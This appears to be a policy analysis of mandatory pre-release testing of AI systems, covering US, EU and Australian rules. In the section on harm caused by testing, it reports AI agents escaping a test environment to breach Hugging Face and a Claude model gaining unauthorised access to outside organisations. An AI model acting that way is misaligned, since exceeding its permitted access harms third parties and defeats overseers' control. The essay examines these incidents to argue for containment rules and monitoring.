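In memo M-25-21 of April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget set stricter rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in conditions like those of real use and assess its likely impact. The agency must then monitor the system once it is in use.

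Pilots are exempt from these minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify each pilot and track it centrally. People should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should still follow the practices where it can.

Some exemption makes sense, because an agency cannot produce the results of a pilot before running it. But a system can stay in "pilot" for years if nobody decides what to do with it. A fixed limit, like the six months in Article 60, would make this harder. So would a rule that the exemption ends on the date in the pilot's plan unless the chief AI officer publishes the results so far.

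In 2025, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published a technical standard for government AI that covers a system from design to decommissioning, including evaluation before deployment and monitoring after it. The advantage of this scope is that somebody has to plan for the system's withdrawal at the start, when the old way of working still exists.

### The case for compulsion

The best argument for requiring trials by law is that a developer can gain by skipping one even when everyone else loses. In the earlier calculation, a trial was worth 34 units to the public but only 6 to a developer that bore a third of the harm, so the developer would skip the trial if the delay meant a loss of 15. A legal duty would make the developer run the trial anyway.

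Making the developer pay for more of the harm would do the same. With the same figures, it would choose to hold the trial if it bore about 55% of the harm instead of a third. An advantage of liability is that the developer, who knows the system best, decides how to test it. But liability works only if injured people can trace the harm to the system and the developer can afford to pay. It will do little about a chatbot that slowly makes its users lonelier, or about an accident whose damages exceed the company's assets. The case for a compulsory trial is therefore strongest for harms that are hard to trace or too large for the developer to compensate.

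Legal requirements can also make evidence comparable. When each developer chooses its own tests, a buyer cannot tell whether one model is safer than another or was just given easier tests. Regulators can require the same measures from all developers, including those that would never volunteer them. A compulsory reporting rule, like the one that lets outsiders check Waymo's crash counts, may provide much of the benefit of a compulsory trial at lower cost.

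A binding rule also protects careful companies from careless rivals, which may explain why OpenAI, the leading advocate of learning from release, supports compulsory testing. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in such a rule, because a large developer can spread the cost of a government test over a billion users, while a small one may not be able to afford it. Legislators can limit the disadvantage to small developers by applying the rule only to models above some level of capability, as the executive order does.

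### The case against

Compulsory trials delay useful systems, and they may delay the country that requires them more than its rivals. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that American limits on release threaten to slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell competing models. This objection is stronger the longer a trial lasts. If a rival is six months behind, the leader will still be ahead after a 30-day test, but might not be after an open-ended review. A law that requires developers to undergo trials can also set a deadline for the testers.

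A deadline does not help if the government lacks people to do the testing. Suppose an institute has four teams and each takes a month to examine a model, so the institute can examine 48 a year. If developers submit 60, then 12 are waiting at the end of the first year, and the next developer to submit a model waits three months for its test to begin. If the law treats silence as approval, as Article 60 does, models still waiting at the deadline are released untested, whereas if it treats silence as refusal, the institute's hiring problems slow the whole industry.

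Supporters of mandatory trials can reply that governments should hire more testers, and that a threshold keeps the number of submissions small. Hiring testers is hard, though, because the institute competes for staff with the companies it tests. Accredited private testers could add capacity, but they have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. To avoid this, the authority could assign testers to developers at random and collect the fee itself.

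A required test can also become a formality. Once developers know what the test contains, they can raise their scores without improving the system. Officials who have never failed a developer may be reluctant to do so. A legal duty to evaluate may leave out what matters most, as it did in the French camera trial.

The best protection against empty trials is to specify in law what a trial must find out. If the law requires only testing before release, a developer could comply by asking a system 50 easy questions. It is much harder to comply with a token test if the law also requires a stated baseline, an exit criterion, a count of missed cases and publication of the result. Authorities can also change the questions regularly and check whether systems that passed comfortably did better in use than those that barely passed. If not, they should change the test or drop it.

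These objections are stronger for general-purpose models than for driverless cars. Driverless cars have one main task, and a regulator can count crashes. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so a compulsory trial can cover only a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. That is a reason to keep the required test narrow, but only a weak reason not to test for well-known dangers at all.

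### Bills in the United States and Australia's choice

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require tests before release. Several proposals would require tests in some form. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations before deployment for algorithms that affect matters such as jobs, housing and credit. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme before release.

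The first of these bills concerns ordinary decisions about individuals, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill concerns disasters, and this difference affects the design of the trial. A lender can test its software in a silent trial and then in a pilot with real applicants, because each mistake is small and the lender can correct it. Testers cannot wait for a model to help with a real attack, so they must rely on staged tasks in a closed environment.

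The Center for American Progress describes two more bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the power to restrict models. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. The September accord is in line with some of the bills, since it says it "may make sense to codify" its steps over time. Trump promised on the same day that the government would not limit AI development.

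Australia considered a general testing requirement and then moved away from it. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including one to test systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 instead relied mainly on existing laws, together with a new AI safety institute. Laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination can punish a company after its system causes harm, but they rarely specify what the company must find out about the system before release.

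### Harm caused by testing

Testing an AI system can harm organisations that have not agreed to take part, although supporters of compulsory trials usually assume that testing is safe, or at least much safer than release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

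The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office had found that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient. The Commission asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

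#### Whether the research exemption applies

The European Commission may not have the power to require trials. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which Apollo Research quotes, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or enters service. Lawmakers wanted to let companies experiment without complying with rules meant for finished products.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the investigation and the doubts about the Act's reach. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relates that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell thinks lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an escaped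 agent into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also concludes that the breach probably falls outside the Act's incident-reporting rules.

A Commission official disagreed, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

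The Act's text partly supports each side. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A test meant to stay inside a closed environment does not fit that definition well.

The Commission could instead rely on the requirement that companies making the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The people who described the planned investigations to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lexis+ notes that, under the Commission's own guidance, some of the duties on model providers apply during development. This seems a better argument than calling an escape a market launch, but the plain wording of the exemption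 still counts against it, and the Commission's guidance does not bind the courts.

A company may also lose the exemption by using a model internally. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as covering only activity before any deployment, internal or external, though it finds some uncertainty about how this applies to general-purpose models. On that reading, whether the exemption covers a test depends partly on whether staff were already using the model for ordinary work at the time.

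#### Rules for the test environment

The Commission's approach would protect outsiders, but whether the Act covers a test would depend on whether the test goes wrong, so developers could not know beforehand which rules to follow. The threat of a fine might encourage stronger precautions, but developers would still not know which precautions are enough.

Lawmakers could amend the exemption so that developers can still choose what to study but must follow containment rules. Biologists who work with dangerous viruses can choose their own experiments, but their buildings have to meet safety standards. A similar rule for AI might require developers to isolate models from the internet when testing their hacking ability, have the tests monitored by people who can stop them, and promptly report incidents to the authority and anyone affected. The rule would not apply to developers of less capable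 models.

The AI Act appears to place more duties on less dangerous tests. A start-up testing software that ranks consenting job applicants must submit a plan, register the test, report serious incidents and be ready to recall the software. If Scannell is right, a developer that tests before release whether a powerful model can break into computers has none of these duties. A law requiring such tests would lead developers to run more of them, so it should also set rules for containing them.
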